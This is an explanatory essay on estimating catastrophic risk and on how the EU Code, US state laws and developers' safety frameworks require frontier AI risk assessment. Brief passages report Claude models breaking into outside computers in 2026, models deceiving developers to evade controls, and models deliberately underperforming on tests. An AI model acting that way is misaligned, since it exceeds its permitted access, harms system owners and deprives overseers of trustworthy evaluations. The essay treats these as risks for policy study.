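Survivors' records can understate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a giant eruption in a given period, and a 10% chance that humans survive one. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 500 have an eruption, and humans survive on 50 of those. Humans also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who estimated the chance from these records would put it at 9%, but the true chance is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone,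 no survivor would find evidence of one.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The arithmetic shows what survivors would see if they knew the chance was 50%. Real survivors have to infer the unknown chance from what they see, and their survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare. According to Thomas, the two effects cancel.

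The mathematics is short. Suppose that the chance of an eruption in each period is *p* and the chance of surviving one is *q*. The probability that a planet goes through *n* periods with *k* eruptions and survives them all is proportional to

*p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *q*ᵏ

The last factor is the same for every value of *p*, so it doesn't affect which value fits the record best. The best fit is *k*/*n*, the frequency the survivors observe. For example, a record of one eruption in 11 periods is about 70 times as likely if the true chance is one in 11 as if it is one in two.

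Thomas gives the example of an observer on Mars who studies the Earth and would exist whatever happened on Earth. This observer and a human have the same evidence about eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that this conclusion depends on contested views about how people should reason from their own existence.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the Cold War. It starts with even odds between a world in which humanity had a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction and one in which it had a 90% chance. For people living after the Cold War, the odds are 90 to 1 in favour of the safer world. Survival is much weaker evidence against a moderate risk. If the two chances of survival were 70% and 90%, the odds would shift only to 9 to 7.

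Long records are more informative. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a one-in-14,000 chance of wiping them out each year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) therefore conclude that the annual risk from natural causes is almost certainly below one in 14,000, and probably below one in 87,000.

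They also tested whether observation selection could undermine this result. If early humans needed a single lucky step to become capable of studying their own past, the limits would change by less than a factor of two, because in a very dangerous world the few who succeeded would have done so early and would see a short history. The bias becomes severe only if reaching that stage always takes a long and nearly fixed time, which they consider implausible.

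For new technologies, the short record is therefore probably a bigger problem than observation selection. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits on the extinction rate offer no guarantee about dangers that early humans never faced, such as nuclear or biological weapons.

### Deciding without knowing

Governments and companies still have to decide, and delaying is also a choice. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that in complex systems, recognising a failure late often does more damage than admitting uncertainty early.

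The best-known rule for such cases is the *precautionary principle*. Under the version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. This allows action on incomplete evidence but sets no threshold for how much evidence is needed. Stronger versions require the developer to show that a technology is safe before anyone may use it, but no one can prove safety completely.

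The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because inaction has risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power as unproven may burn more coal and lose more lives. Sunstein preferred a narrower principle, under which governments give special weight to the worst outcomes when these are catastrophic and nobody can assign them probabilities. This helps when only one option could end in catastrophe, but is less useful when a government fears both building an AI system in haste and letting a rival build one first.

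A *safety margin* requires less agreement about probabilities. Engineers design a bridge to carry several times the load they expect, which protects it against errors they haven't identified. A threefold allowance for yield would have covered the error at Castle Bravo. But a margin has to apply to something measurable. An AI developer can tighten its safeguards well before a model reaches a worrying test score, though this helps little if the danger comes from an ability the test doesn't measure.

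Reversibility matters because people can learn while they wait. Suppose that releasing a technology brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. If the release is irreversible, its expected value is

(0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 100) = 4.5

Suppose a year's delay reduces the value by 1 but is certain to reveal whether the technology is dangerous. The developer can then cancel the release if it is dangerous, so the expected value rises to (0.95 × 10) − 1 = 8.5. Waiting is better even though immediate release looked worthwhile. If the year reveals nothing, waiting lowers the value to 3.5. The case for a delay therefore depends on what people will do with the time, such as running a trial or testing the safeguards, and on whether they would cancel the release if the results were bad.

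## What must developers and regulators do before release?

Most American and European laws on AI catastrophes require the largest developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document describing how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents. These laws don't specify when a developer must cancel a release. The European Union goes further by providing a written procedure for finding pathways to harm before a model goes on the market, though companies may comply with the law in other ways.

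### The European Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties came into force on 2 August 2025, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the procedure, which companies can follow voluntarily to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta declined, but the Act still applies to Meta's models.

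A signatory must complete the whole procedure before putting a model on the European market. It first lists the risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It considers the model's abilities and tendencies, how people will use it, and past incidents and near misses. Every list includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

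For each risk, the company then writes scenarios in which it might occur. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, one scenario might describe a criminal group using it to attack a hospital. The company decides how many scenarios it needs and how detailed they should be.

Next the company carries out risk modelling, which the Code's glossary defines as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" to harm. This is the clearest duty to search for pathways in any of these rules. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines only as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. The Code doesn't name a method, so a company could use fault trees, STPA or something else. This leaves room for the better methods the Code is meant to encourage. But Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on the state of the art in AI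 risk modelling, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had fallen short of it.

The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can use numbers, but a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set and justified itself. These are normally tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company must leave a safety margin in case tests are weak, safeguards fail or the model's abilities improve after the assessment. If the risk is too high, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the steps. It must also forecast when its models will reach the next tier. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, signatories have discussed combining these forecasts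 into one for the whole industry.

The company sends its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before release, including the results of its modelling and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Independent evaluators must normally also test the model. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests, longer than SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra.

War between states is not one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to assess. A company could include it under "public security", and the Code lists the balance between attack and defence as a possible source of risk. But the company would have to identify the pathway on its own and show that it was specific to the most capable models. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military purposes.

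### State laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework. According to the text archived by AGORA, the framework must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from using its models internally. By the day it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for that model.

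A developer therefore has to explain how it looks for danger and then do what it said it would. It doesn't have to write scenarios, trace pathways or estimate probabilities. Legislators partly chose the pathways when they limited the definition of catastrophic risk to three kinds of conduct by a model. They also excluded risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so if US forces lawfully used a model in a way that led to war, the deaths wouldn't count.

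The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks. They must also file a disclosure statement, which covers their owners and contact details but not their hazards, with a new state office that can make rules under the act. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not include that ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports.

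Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer that followed a framework that omits a catastrophic pathway could pass. California's legislators planned audits from 2030 but dropped them, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

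| | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Duty to model pathways | Yes, for signatories | No | No | No |
| Duty to publish a framework | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
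| Outside check | Tests of the model, with exceptions | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the Illinois dates. New York and Illinois can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

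Incident reports can reveal pathways that nobody listed, but only after something has gone wrong. They are most useful when they include near misses, but California's legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A loss of control, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into outside computers apparently injured nobody, so they probably would not have qualified. Harm is not required when a model deceives its developers to get around controls, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

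### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

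The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsors introduced it in July to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the revised version, like the other two, would leave stronger state laws in place.

Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

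### What developers put on their own lists

Since the state laws leave most of the method to developers, a lot depends on how each company decides which risks to include.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain its criteria for choosing threat models. The eight misalignment pathways in its August report came from this process. The policy doesn't prescribe a way to search for new threats. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them.

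Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a risk if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three risks met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put other risks, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, on a second list for further research.

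Google DeepMind looks for ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need to contribute to it. It calls these "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment.

In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It then described threat scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Experts could propose new outcomes or scenarios at workshops. Any method that starts from outcomes can miss those nobody has named. The word "uniquely" could also exclude a danger that several companies' models pose equally.

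None of these frameworks has a threshold for war between states. Anthropic's comes closest, since its threshold for automated research mentions threats to international security and "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power", but for now Anthropic tests only whether models can automate AI research. OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission, because they require a risk to be measurable, and no test of a single model can measure whether a rival government would fear losing its nuclear deterrent.

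A company can reasonably defend leaving war out of its risk assessment, because it can retrain or withhold a model but can't negotiate with foreign governments. Someone else would then have to examine how the technology could lead to war, and governments' legal reviews of new weapons don't cover this.

### How other industries divide the work

In each of these cases, the organisation that wants to go ahead does the first analysis:

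| Activity | Who analyses the risk | Who checks the analysis | Who sets the tolerable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plant | The applicant | The NRC and its expert advisory committee | The NRC |
| US airliner | The manufacturer | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly through the manufacturer's employees | The FAA |
| Federally funded pathogen research in the US, under a 2024 policy | The researcher | The research institution, then the funding agency | Officials, case by case |
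| AI model under the EU Code | The developer | The AI Office, with outside evaluators | The developer, which must justify its choice |
| AI model in California | The developer | Nobody has to check it before release | The developer |

The biggest difference is in who sets the tolerable risk. In 1986 the NRC adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If that risk is about five in 10,000 a year, the reactor's share is

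0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

or one in 2 million. An applicant can argue about whether its design meets that goal, but it can't choose an easier one. AI developers choose their own thresholds and can change them. For example, earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic has dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

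A regulator's safety standard is effective only if someone reliably checks the analysis used to show that a product meets it. The FAA allows some employees of aircraft manufacturers to approve work on its behalf, and it delegated much of the assessment of new flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, killed 346 people. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over the employees who approve work on its behalf.

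Pathogen research is closer to AI because neither field has an agreed figure for tolerable risk. Under the 2024 US policy, researchers first judged whether their own experiments needed review. If a researcher failed to recognise a danger, the reviewers might never see the proposal. In May 2025 a presidential order halted federal funding for the most dangerous pathogen research and told officials to revise or replace the policy.

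### Who should look, and when

SB 53 relies largely on self-assessment because companies have most of the technical expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this as a first step. It argues that governments know too little to write detailed rules but could leave society exposed by waiting, so they should require companies to disclose evidence and give public bodies the means to check it. The weakness of self-assessment is that a company has to search for reasons to delay its own product. Even conscientious staff may share assumptions that hide a pathway.

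Outside reviewers bring different assumptions, but the company often decides when to involve them. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic's leaders or its oversight trust decide whether both conditions are met, although the trust can also request a review at any time. METR has reviewed part of the August report.

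Independent reviewers are also hard to find. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the state's incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they leave fewer people with no ties to the companies or regulators. The Belfer Center's survey of published findings suggests that even a good outside assessment may change little.

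The SAFE AI Act proposes embedding evaluators in companies, where they could watch a model during training and question the people building it. They would have a better chance of finding a pathway that begins in an internal research system than someone given the finished model for three weeks. But they might come to see the company's problems as its staff do. The NRC faces the same risk with the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants, and limits how long they stay at one site. Those inspectors work for the regulator, as the Act's evaluators would, but the FAA's delegates do not.

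These arrangements are all less useful if the assessment comes after a company has started using the model internally. California's large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. In both cases, employees could be using a dangerous model for weeks before anyone outside the company learns of it. The EU Code requires lighter tests at chosen points throughout development, but a company can normally leave the full procedure until just before the model goes on the market, and must then repeat it whenever certain conditions are met.

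Developers object to an earlier deadline because they produce many versions of a model during training and could not fully assess each one. They also learn what a version can do partly by using it. One compromise is to require an assessment before certain uses, such as letting a model conduct research on its own or giving it access to the systems that monitor it.

### Cost and secrecy

Outside approval can be expensive and slow. NuScale, an American company developing small nuclear reactors, spent more than $500 million preparing its first design and a 12,000-page application, which the NRC took about three and a half years to review. An AI model would be obsolete before a review that long ended. Expensive rules also favour large companies, which is one reason the states apply their main duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

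The European Commission's Code lets a company skip some steps for a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor improvements that don't affect the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different scenario, though whether it foresees one depends on how thoroughly it looks.

Secrecy is harder to deal with because the three state laws allow developers to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These reasons are legitimate, but they cover much of what an outsider would need to judge whether a list of pathways is complete. The states also keep developers' summaries of internal risks out of public records.

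Publishing a pathway in detail can be dangerous if it helps someone follow it. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of two studies on how bird flu might spread between mammals. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed the details to watch for dangerous strains. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published them in full.

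The case for keeping a pathway secret is strongest when the pathway consists of steps a person could take and publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. The case is weaker for accidents and structural risks. For example, describing how a false alarm could lead to nuclear war doesn't give anyone a weapon, and governments can prevent such a war only if they know about the danger.

Developers can also share a pathway privately. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying pathways and give them to policymakers, with advice on detecting and responding to them. This keeps the details from the public but doesn't help a rival developer whose model has the same ability, unless a government passes on the warning.

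The EU Code lets outside evaluators publish their findings, but, as in software security, a company may ask them to wait up to 30 working days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's external reviewers see a nearly unredacted version of the risk report and comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified. Readers still can't check the redacted material themselves, but they can rely on the judgment of someone outside the company.
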